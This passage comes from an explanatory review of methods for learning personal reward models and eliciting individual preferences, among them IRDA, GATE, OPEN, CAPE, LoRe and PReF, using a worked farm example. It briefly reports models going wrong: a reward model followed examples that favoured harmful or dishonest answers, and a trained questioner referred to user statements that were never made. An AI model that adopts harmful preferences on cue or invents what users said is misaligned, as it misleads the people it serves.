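The preprint and the conference paper differ on whether the baseline included the extra example that the system asked about because it was unsure. According to the preprint, the baseline used only the explanations people gave before they reflected, so it lacked that example, the system's guess about their criteria, their reply, and any revised explanations. According to the conference paper, the baseline's examples came from both the initial selection and the uncertainty step, so it included the extra one. The graphs in both papers plot IRDA and the baseline at the same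 number of examples, four for the farm and six for the cars. That fits the conference paper's description better but doesn't settle which is correct.

IRDA had more information under either description. Ruth's reply about garbage and returned visits would help almost any system predict her labels. She may have worked this out by reflecting, or she may have known it all along and had no reason to say it. In the second case, a form that asked "Does anything else matter to you?" might have worked as well. The system's own guess could also help, because it gives the language model an explicit criterion to apply later.

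The order of events also favoured IRDA. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if they had changed their minds, the explanations they had given to the baseline no longer matched their labels. The dialogue may have shaped those labels.

Most participants did little of the revising that the method is named for. Everyone replied to the system's guess, but only seven of the 21 farming participants and one of the nine car participants went back to explain the examples again. The gain was no smaller in the car study, even though a smaller share of participants did this. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their views even when those views don't change. That may be right, but the same results would be expected if the benefit came from having more of the person's words in the prompt.

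In the master's thesis *Deliberative Machines*, Blair (2025) writes that IRDA improves on non-reflective baselines in accuracy and sample efficiency, "especially when values are heterogeneous". IRDA's accuracy gain over the verbal baseline was 9 points in the farm study, where people disagreed more, and 12 points in the car study, where they disagreed less. The two studies used different accuracy measures, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a larger gain where values vary more. The results against the neural networks do fit the claim, since IRDA beat them in the farm study and lost to them in the car study.

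The interviews suggest that some people did reflect, though they can't show that reflecting made the models more accurate. Several farming participants said that the system's suggestions made them reconsider or narrow down what they meant by respect, and two said the system raised things they hadn't thought of. But one car participant said that their rules "remained consistent throughout", and another decided three or four of the hardest dilemmas on "vibes", which no explanation would convey to a reward model.

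A better experiment would randomly assign people either to the reflective dialogue or to spend the same amount of time explaining more examples. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a similar control in an experiment on a related question, in which some of the 200 adults chatted with a language model and others read a fixed AI-written response. The two IRDA studies support the claim that the whole procedure works better than part of it, but they don't show that reflection is the reason.

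### Would newer models do better?

The language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and their limitations may have caused some of the errors. A verbal reward model can fail because it has misunderstood Ruth's values or because it has misread the grid, for example by missing that the agent took an apple. Better models would probably misread the grid less often, and perhaps misunderstand Ruth less often too. The published scores combine both kinds of error, but asking the model simple factual questions, such as whether the agent left its orchard, would help to separate them.

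No one seems to have published a replication of IRDA with a newer model. The closest later studies each cover only part of the procedure. Two of them use PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people said what they wanted from AI systems and then rated chatbots' answers. In a preliminary experiment, *P-GenRM* (2026) had OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, judge answers from this dataset. o3's judgements were consistently more accurate when the prompt included a description of the user's preferences. This supports the idea that a capable model can use what people say about themselves, but the experiment involved no dialogue and no new participants.

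In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 PRISM participants to see which kinds of statement are useful. The participants had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, before scoring several chatbots' answers to the same prompt. People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer chatbots that other people saw as strong on it, but their priorities did not predict how they responded to the measurable text features the researchers had chosen to represent those qualities. Specific comments were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

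This favours the way IRDA asks its questions, because a participant who explains what was wrong with a particular trajectory is giving something closer to a specific comment than to a general priority. The study gives less support to personal models. Personal information improved the accuracy of predicted choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between people, especially in how much they cared about length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. IRDA's explained examples are meant to get around this shortage of data. Nobody has yet shown that they do so for chatbot answers, and Blair and colleagues list language model alignment among the settings that future work should test.

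*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study in which a chatbot inferred people's values from a few weeks of casual conversation and then explained its inferences to them. The researchers aimed to measure how people perceived this description of their values, and explicitly did not aim to measure how well the AI predicted anything. Users' impressions can't show how accurate a reward model would be, because a participant might find the description convincing even if a reward model built from it would often wrongly predict what they want.

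## Which questions should the system ask?

Open questions seem best for finding out which considerations matter to someone, while concrete examples and comparisons are better for finding out how much each one matters. This is partly a guess, because nobody seems to have tested all the main kinds of question against one another. To learn what Ruth means by respect, a system could ask her five kinds:

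| Kind of question | What Ruth might see |
|---|---|
| Judge an example | A video of the agent: "Is this respectful?" |
| Choose between two | Two videos: "Which agent is more respectful?" |
| Answer an open question | "What should a respectful agent do about garbage?" |
| Confirm a criterion | "Does it matter whether the neighbour intruded first?" |
| Adjust a dimension | A slider that makes the agent cross boundaries more or less freely, and a video that changes as she moves it |

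Ruth can judge a video or choose between two without putting her values into words, but each answer reveals little. An open answer can reveal much more, including things the designers never thought of, though it takes more effort to give and the system may misread it. A suggested criterion is so easy to confirm that Ruth may agree to one she would never have raised herself. A slider lets her show degree, which is hard to express in words.

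### Five minutes of questions from GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared three of these kinds of question with older ways of stating preferences, in an experiment with 388 people. They called their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). Each participant worked in one of three domains:

- which online articles they would like to read
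- when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread
- which strings of text look like valid email addresses

GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes. Depending on the group, it asked them to judge examples it had generated, answer yes-or-no questions, or answer open-ended questions. Other participants instead spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing. Everyone then answered test questions, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript or the description. The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers, and how quickly that probability rose over the five minutes.

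Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions in all three domains, although the difference in the stealing-bread domain could have been due to chance. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat having people label real articles from a large collection. Each group had only about 20 to 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences between types of questions.

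People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

The people who wrote descriptions also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On average, they rated how well they had covered their taste in articles at 5.3 out of 7 before the test, but at 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

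Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing various characters, such as a follower of Kant's ethics. The simulated results predicted fairly well which methods would work best on real people for articles and emails, but not for stealing bread. Newer models may be better at playing people, but the result for stealing bread is a reason to be careful with methods tested only on simulated users, especially on moral subjects.

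### How much an answer is worth

The GATE prompts told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could, but nothing in the procedure measured how informative a question was. Expected information gain does this. It is the amount by which the system's uncertainty about a person should fall, on average, once they answer:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H(\theta \mid y, q)$$

Here $\theta$ is what the system is trying to learn about the person, $q$ is a question and $y$ is a possible answer. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For hypotheses with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one hypothesis is certain. The formula averages over the possible answers because the system has to choose the question before it knows the answer.

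Suppose the system has two hypotheses about Ruth and treats them as equally likely. Either she judges the agent only by whether it stays in its own orchard, or she judges it only by whether it clears up garbage. The system could show her any of three videos:

- **Tidying next door.** The agent crosses into a neighbour's orchard and clears all the garbage there. The boundary hypothesis predicts "disrespectful" with certainty, and the garbage hypothesis predicts "respectful" with certainty. Ruth's answer would settle the matter, so the question is worth 1 bit.
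- **A borderline case.** The agent steps one square over the line and picks up one of several pieces of garbage. The hypotheses still make opposite predictions, but each expects Ruth to answer as predicted only 80% of the time. Whatever she says, one hypothesis rises to 80% and the other falls to 20%. The remaining entropy is $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$ bits, so the question is worth about 0.28 bits.
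- **A returned visit.** A neighbour wanders through the blue agent's orchard, and the blue agent later wanders through the neighbour's, touching nothing and leaving the garbage where it is. Both hypotheses predict "disrespectful", so the answer can't favour either one and the question is worth nothing.

A question can be useless even when its answer is very uncertain. If both hypotheses gave Ruth a 50% chance of saying "respectful", the system couldn't predict her answer, but her answer wouldn't help it choose between the hypotheses. IRDA asks about whichever example has the most uncertain prediction, so it can waste questions on such cases.

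### Choosing comparisons by calculation

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system that used expected information gain to choose questions about news articles. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. OPEN then represented a reader as a set of weights, one for each feature. An article's reward was the sum of the weights of its features, and OPEN used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict choices from these rewards.

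OPEN kept a large sample of possible sets of weights and updated it after every answer. Suppose one set gives option A a reward 2 higher than option B, and another gives A a reward 1 lower. The reader has an 88% chance of choosing A under the first set and a 27% chance under the second. If the reader chooses A, the probability of the first set relative to the second roughly triples.

Each option in a question had exactly two of the ten features, which allows 990 pairs of options. OPEN picked the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turned it into a readable question with two invented articles.

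About 40 people in each group answered questions for five minutes, then chose between 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 chose for itself. Given the same answers, OPEN's weights also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did by reading the conversation. OPEN learned significantly less when people saw raw lists of features instead of written questions.

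When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions far outperformed comparisons, including the ones OPEN had chosen. OPEN did better still when it made its own predictions, but it can't use answers to open questions because it updates its weights only from choices. Handa and colleagues suggest looking for a way to combine the two. An obvious approach would be to find the features with open questions and set their weights with comparisons. The open questions in this experiment weren't ideal, though. Participants complained that GPT-4 repeated itself, and one said it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

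Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices worse than OPEN's weights did, and the researchers conclude that people's own rankings are a poor guide to their preferences. But OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking, so part of the problem is that rankings leave out how much more one feature matters than another. Someone who ranks science above politics, and politics above cooking, might still prefer an article about politics and cooking to one about science.

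### Showing degree with a slider

People could also set the strength of a preference directly, by adjusting a visible control. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) is an interface that lets people do this for writing style. A language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the system finds the main ways the model's internal activity differs between them. It labels up to three of these differences and shows each as a slider, with sample text for both ends. When the writer moves a slider, the system shifts the model's activity in that direction and produces a new draft.

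Sixteen people tried both the sliders and an ordinary prompt box. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and felt about equally successful with both. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

Sliders could therefore help people who recognise what they want only when they see it. But the system suggests sliders only for qualities that vary across the model's own responses. If every response is equally formal, it won't suggest a slider for formality, although the writer can add one by naming it. The study was about editing drafts and didn't build reward models, so it doesn't show whether slider settings would predict anyone's later judgements.

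### Using what other people want

A new user's first answers reveal more if the system has already learned which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) applies this idea in a system called CAPE. It learns from earlier users' complete preference profiles that, for example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. When a new user answers a question, CAPE updates its predictions about all their other preferences, including those its questions never cover. It then chooses the next question by expected information gain or by a simpler measure of uncertainty.

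The test problems came from medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, and users differed in how they wanted the answers explained. For each problem, CAPE considered 15 criteria and could ask about five. A typical user cared about only two to four criteria. A language model then wrote an answer to suit the predicted preferences. The scoring scale ran from 0%, for an answer written with no information about the user, to 100%, for one written with the user's full profile.

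CAPE averaged 80.8%, although its model of users has only about 12,000 parameters. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions, averaged 68.5%. The larger model tended to ask everyone the same questions. Bose and colleagues attribute this to its training, which gave it a single reward at the end of each conversation and so didn't show which questions had helped.

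A system that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5% overall, and between 72% and 82% depending on the subject. CAPE's five questions added only about five points to that, so most of its score came from assuming average preferences. The system that asked no questions also beat the reinforcement-learning model in three of the four subjects. Choosing CAPE's questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per user.

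All of these users were simulated, and they gave short, consistent answers. When Bose and colleagues tried a more talkative simulated user, the reinforcement-learning model began referring to earlier statements the user had never made, and the simulated user went along with it, though a real person would presumably object.

CAPE would also be hard to apply to respect on the farm. It needs a list of criteria and a set of complete profiles before it starts, whereas the researchers in the farming study had to talk to people to discover the 12 criteria. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that CAPE doesn't help users form preferences they haven't yet considered.

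### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train a language model on examples of good questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) creates these examples from complete profiles of people's taste in films. A language model sorts the items in a profile from general, such as a liking for action films, to specific, such as a favourite director, and writes questions that would reveal them. The procedure then deletes the items one by one, starting with the most specific. Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the remaining profile with the question that would recover the deleted item.

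The researchers trained Gemma 7B, a small Google model, on these examples. They report that it learned to begin with broad questions and narrow down, and that its questions recovered more of the true profile. Again, the users were simulated. A language model had written their profiles from real film ratings, and another model played the users, answering "I don't know" if the profile didn't contain the answer.

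That makes sense for favourite directors but less so for values. Ruth worked out her view of returned visits during the dialogue, but a model trained to recover finished profiles has no training examples of questions that help someone form a view.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalize agents for bothering the user. They train coding and research agents on vague requests from simulated users. An agent loses 0.1 points for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as reading through code. It gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. On a task of locating the code behind a problem, training raised the share of sessions that demanded little of the user from 44% to 76%. Without this part of the reward, the share fell to 38%. In a follow-up study of coding tasks, real users were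 more satisfied with the trained agents.

These penalties suit an agent that needs missing details about a task, but in a conversation about respect they could discourage the most useful questions. If a question makes Ruth stop, think and admit she doesn't know, the agent loses points, even though she may be starting to work out what she means.

### Turning answers into rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe a system called CLIPR that writes down what it has learned as a short list of rules. Suppose someone asks a household robot for a drink to go with a sandwich, and the robot could bring iced tea, water or coffee. CLIPR starts with about ten requests like this and the options for each, but no correct answers. From there it works as follows:

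1. A language model looks for ways in which the options differ, such as temperature or sweetness, that the conversation hasn't covered yet.
2. It asks the user about one of them, and repeats both steps until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit on questions.
3. It turns the answers into numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."
4. As the robot makes decisions, the user accepts or corrects each one. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the model may ask a follow-up question and propose new rules.
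5. CLIPR adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

On three benchmarks with simulated users, CLIPR picked the preferred action 83% of the time for kitchen tasks, 48% for tidying a house and 67% for fetching objects. GATE, which keeps the whole conversation instead of writing rules as CLIPR does, picked it 64%, 34% and 60% of the time. These figures are averages over four language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so writing rules seems to help even with fairly recent models.

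Thirty people then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, a method that learns from users' corrections. On 14 kitchen decisions similar to the ones CLIPR had started with, CLIPR was right 84% of the time, GATE 70% and CIPHER 61%. On 41 less similar decisions, the scores were 87%, 85% and 81%, and CLIPR's lead was statistically significant only over CIPHER. CLIPR and GATE both began with up to five open questions, so CLIPR's advantage on the similar decisions probably comes from its rules and follow-up questions.

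The study used a fixed preference profile for all three methods, and CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable while it is in use. This allows a clean comparison of how well the methods capture settled preferences, but it leaves out people who are still making up their minds.

Rules also have practical advantages over a transcript. Ruth could read a list of rules and cross out one she disagreed with. Hyk and Saisubramanian found that rules written by one language model often worked well when another model applied them, so Ruth's rules might still work if a provider replaced the language model behind her reward model.

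### When choosing questions carefully backfires

Active learning methods use earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that these methods rely on assumptions that may fail for moral questions. Their main example is choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as each patient's waiting time and number of dependents.

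They tested the argument by simulating people who made up to 50 choices between cases with 3 to 15 features. For most of the tests, the simulated person and the system both scored a case by adding up weighted features. The researchers compared two forms of active learning with asking random questions, and introduced three kinds of problem:

- **Changes of mind.** With five features, the Bayesian form of active learning usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 choices, both forms often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.
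- **The wrong model.** Some simulated people used if-then rules, gave a feature more weight when another was present, or considered facts the system didn't have. The further they were from the system's assumptions, the less active learning helped, until it did about as well as random questions.
- **Inconsistent answers.** If people had fixed weights but sometimes slipped, mostly on close calls, the Bayesian form still beat random questions. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active learning gave almost no benefit.

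These simulations show what can go wrong, but not how often it would happen with real people. People do sometimes change their answers when researchers repeat a kidney dilemma.

The three farm videos show how a wrong model can keep the system from asking a question that would reveal the error. The system was considering only two hypotheses, that Ruth cares only about boundaries or only about garbage, and neither is true. She accepts returned visits, so her answer to the returned-visit video would contradict both. But both hypotheses predict the same answer to that video, so its expected information gain is zero and the system won't choose it.

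The system instead shows Ruth the agent tidying next door, because her answer is expected to provide a full bit of information. Ruth approves, since she allows crossing the boundary to clear up garbage. The system then assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that she cares only about garbage, and calculates that no further question would be informative. Her reward model would now rate an agent that steals apples as acceptable, as long as it clears up the garbage.

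Real systems consider more hypotheses and allow for noise, so they rarely become this certain this quickly. They still can't calculate the value of learning about a criterion that none of their hypotheses includes. A random question might show that a criterion is missing, and an open question such as "What else would matter to you?" is probably more likely to.

Keswani and colleagues suggest letting the system consider a wider range of models, and discarding early answers or giving them less weight if people's views are likely to shift. Reflective dialogue is partly meant to let views shift. If Ruth changes her mind about returned visits halfway through, the system should stop using her earlier answer to choose questions, even though that leaves it with fewer answers to work from.

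## Can a personal reward model be learned from choices instead of conversation?

A system can build a personal reward model from about four to fifteen of someone's choices, as long as it has already learned from many other people's choices how preferences tend to vary. The person doesn't have to explain anything. But the system can describe the person only in terms of differences it found among those other people.

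Training a personal reward model from scratch is much harder, as the individual networks in the farming study showed. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as one that also learned from other users' data.

### Shared scores and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe a simple way to borrow, called low-rank reward modeling. The system learns a small number of basis functions, $V_1$ to $V_K$. Each one gives every response a score, which is the same for everybody. A person $n$ is a list of $K$ weights, and their reward for a response is the weighted sum of its scores:

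$$R_n(x) = w_n \cdot V(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k} V_k(x)$$

In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

LoRe scores chatbot answers, but the arithmetic would be the same on the farm. Suppose there are two basis functions, and the first happens to reward keeping to one's own orchard while the second rewards clearing garbage. In trajectory $x$ the agent stays at home with garbage lying around it, so $V(x) = (0.9, 0.2)$. In trajectory $y$ it crosses a boundary to clean up, so $V(y) = (0.4, 0.8)$. Two people would score them as follows:

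| Weights | Reward for $x$ | Reward for $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with the first set of weights has a 54% chance of choosing $x$, and someone with the second has a 59% chance of choosing $y$. Both chances are near 50% because the scores in this example are small.

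"Low-rank" refers to how few numbers are needed to represent everyone's rewards. A table of 1,000 people's rewards for 10,000 responses has ten million entries. If two basis functions are enough, two weights per person and two scores per response determine all of them, which is 22,000 numbers. LoRe calculates the scores from each response's text, so it can also score responses that aren't in the table. In the experiments, an existing reward model turned each response into 4,096 numbers, and each basis function was a weighted sum of those numbers.

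Training fits the basis functions and everyone's weights together. If $D_n$ is the set of person $n$'s comparisons, and $c$ and $r$ are the chosen and rejected responses in each one, LoRe minimises

$$\sum_n \frac{1}{|D_n|} \sum_{(c,r) \in D_n} \ln\left(1 + e^{-w_n \cdot (V(c) - V(r))}\right)$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, except that each person has their own weights. Dividing by $|D_n|$ stops people who made many choices from dominating the result.

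### Adding a new person

When Ruth arrives, the system keeps the basis functions as they are and fits only her weights. Suppose she chooses $y$ over $x$, since she doesn't mind the agent crossing a boundary to clear up garbage. If her weights are $(w, 1-w)$, the reward difference in favour of $y$ is

$$0.6(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.6 - 1.1w$$

This is largest when $w$ is 0, so the best-fitting weights are (0, 1), which would mean Ruth doesn't care about boundaries at all. A single choice always pushes the fit to an extreme. More choices usually pull it back, but you can't tell from the fitted weights whether they rest on one choice or fifty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for ignoring this uncertainty, and for estimating each new user's weights without using other users' weights, which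 could indicate which values are likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising large weights and by choosing comparisons that should narrow down the weights fastest. With their system, PReF, 15 chosen comparisons did as well as more than 40 random ones.

PReF was also tested on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices between pairs of answers, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version rewritten to suit their fitted weights. The volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 77%. The basis functions came entirely from simulated users with traits such as a preference for short answers, so patterns learned from simulations can carry over to real people to some extent. But the rewriting may have improved some answers for everyone. Showing volunteers answers rewritten for somebody else would have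 separated this general improvement from the effect of personalization.

An older method, variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a neural network to compress a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, instead of fitting weights for each new person. A second network takes this list and a response and outputs a reward. During training, VPL adds random noise to the list, which encourages the second network to produce sensible rewards for people who don't exactly match any training user. VPL now serves mainly as a baseline. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on simulated users, it scored 78% with five answers from each user and 80% with ten or twenty, while PReF rose from 77% to 85%.

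### What the benchmarks measure

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on people whose choices had played no part in training the basis functions. The table gives the share of their other choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Test data | New people | Comparisons from each | One shared model | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
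| Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark simulates each user's preferences as a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is the same structure LoRe assumes. The pairs were also easy, because each one compared the user's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. LoRe can evidently recover this structure where it exists, but the test can't show whether real people's preferences have it.

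The Reddit annotators were real people, and LoRe's lead over the shared model was 2.4 percentage points after 50 comparisons from each of them.

LoRe's most striking result is on PRISM, where it gained ten points from about four comparisons per person. This is hard to reconcile with Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis of the same dataset, in which personal information barely improved predictions. The two studies used different models and measures, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the shared model in the LoRe experiment. The shared model and LoRe's basis functions are all weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers, so the shared model could in principle have learned whatever reward LoRe gives an average person. If it was badly fitted, some of the ten-point gain does not come from individual differences. One could test this by giving everybody LoRe's average weights. If accuracy stayed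 near 71%, knowing the individual would be adding little.

### Reading past choices from a prompt

A system can also put someone's past comparisons in a prompt and let a language model work out the pattern. This resembles a verbal reward model, but the prompt contains only the person's choices, without the explanations that IRDA uses.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that models trained to predict a person's preferences from their past choices can largely ignore which response the person chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, so that it described someone who would want the opposite response. The models still made their original prediction about 86% of the time. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

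Their alternative, a form of test-time training called P-TTT, makes a small change to the model's own weights for each person. Let $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ be the model's internal representations of the responses the person chose and rejected in comparison $i$, and let $k$ represent a new response. In a simplified version of the method, the new response's reward changes by

$$\Delta r = c \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-) \cdot k$$

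where $c$ is a positive constant. A response gains reward if it is more like the ones the person chose than the ones they rejected. Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the model can't ignore them. In the swapping test, P-TTT changed its prediction 78% of the time.

With four comparisons per user, and a language model of only half a billion parameters, the accuracy scores were:

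| Benchmark | Simulated users | Comparisons in the prompt | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2 types | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 4 types | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 120 mixtures of ten reward models | 51.1% | 61.3% |

UF-P-2 contains one user who always prefers the more helpful response and another who always prefers the more honest one. The same two appear in training and testing, so the task is only to identify which of the two made the choices. Real users differ in many more ways, and accuracy was much lower on the other two benchmarks. The PersonalLLM score isn't comparable with LoRe's 93.3%, because LoRe used nine comparisons per user and started from a model already trained to judge responses.

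Larger models with different training can make better use of a prompt. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained models of three and four billion parameters to give a range of plausible probabilities in place of a single one. If $\mu$ is the predicted chance that someone prefers A to B, and $\tau$ measures the strength of the evidence, the range follows a Beta distribution:

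$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \sim \text{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau)$$

With $\mu = 0.7$ and $\tau = 10$, the prediction is 70% with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If $\tau$ is 100, the prediction is still 70%, but the standard deviation is under 5 points. LoRe's fitted weights don't include a measure of uncertainty.

On RM-Bench, a general test of judgements about chat, safety, code and mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example comparison to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the method's main advantage is that examples can change which answers it prefers. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them up to 89% of the time. When only some of the examples were reversed, the share of its judgements that followed the reversed preference roughly matched the share of reversed examples. One person's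 taste is harder to learn than the standards in these tests, which were each shared by a whole set of examples, and few people would want to supply 64 comparisons.

*P-GenRM* comes closer to an explanation by writing out the qualities to score an answer on, which for one user might include "Philosophical Engagement", "Openness" and "Nuance". Its test sets are personalised versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. An ordinary fine-tuned reward model scored about 63% on the PRISM set and 67 to 71% on the Chatbot Arena set. P-GenRM's developers report better and faster results than earlier personalised methods on the Chatbot Arena set. A list of qualities is easier to check than a list of weights, but the person hasn't necessarily agreed that these qualities were the reason for their choices.

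### Attaching a reason to each choice

A person could also give a short reason for their choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every training comparison, a reward model can predict all the choices from colour alone. It will then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

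Their system, ReCouPLe, turns the reason ("the cube is larger") into a list of numbers, $\psi$, and does the same for a trajectory, $\phi$. It then splits the trajectory into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2} \psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$ explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two trajectories' rewards from $\phi_{\perp}$. If size falls in $\phi_{\parallel}$ and colour in $\phi_{\perp}$, the model can no longer use colour to explain why the person chose the red box.

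Hwang and colleagues trained models on two simulated tasks, picking up the larger cube and placing it, and then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a model trained on choices alone predicted 60% of preferences correctly, compared with 82% for ReCouPLe. With image inputs, the scores were 17% and 71%. The 17% is far below chance, as one would expect from a model that relies mostly on colour. When only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, ReCouPLe still scored 78% on the version without images.

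A program generated all these choices and reasons, and the reasons were always true, but Ruth's might not be. She could say she objects to the agent crossing the boundary when the theft that followed is what bothers her, and ReCouPLe would then train the model to disregard the theft. Still, asking for a reason after every fourth choice would take much less time than a full dialogue.

### Learning from corrections

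A model fitted to old choices goes out of date when the person changes their mind. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps short written notes about each user instead of a reward model. If a request is unclear and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. When the user corrects a mistake, the agent updates the notes. For instance, a user might say that they like Coke but prefer tea when they are sleepy.

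The researchers simulated 40 users with household requests, let the agent learn, and tested it without further feedback. They then changed the users' preferences and repeated the process:

| Agent | Success with original preferences | Success after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

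After the change, the agent that only asked questions did worse than the one with no memory. Its notes already contained an answer, so it did not ask. IRDA could fail in the same way, because it stops asking once its predictions look certain. Corrections avoid this, though the user has to put up with a mistake first.

### Choices compared with dialogue

Choices probably take less of the person's time than conversation. If people made PReF's 15 comparisons as quickly as participants labelled dilemmas in the car study, they would need about three and a half minutes, far less than an IRDA dialogue takes. The real saving may be smaller, because reading two long chatbot answers takes longer than judging a simple dilemma.

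More of the effort comes earlier, because someone has to collect many people's choices and record who made each one. Shenfeld and colleagues wanted several people's judgements of the same pairs, which most datasets lack, so they used language models to simulate the missing annotators. Once the basis functions exist, adding another person takes very little work. A low-rank system scores a response once and can then calculate thousands of people's rewards from that result with simple arithmetic, whereas a verbal reward model must reread each person's conversation for every judgement.

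Dialogue is much easier to inspect. Ruth can reread what she said, but weights of (0.2, 0.8) mean nothing to her unless somebody can say what the basis functions measure. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, notes that they are "not inherently interpretable". They aren't even unique if weights can take any value, because

$$w_1V_1 + w_2V_2 = w_1(V_1 + V_2) + (w_2 - w_1)V_2$$

The right-hand side uses $V_1 + V_2$ and $V_2$ as the basis functions, and Ruth's weights become (0.2, 0.6). Every prediction stays the same, so we can't tell from her choices which description of her is correct. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name each of their basis functions by looking at the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", are helpful, but they are guesses.

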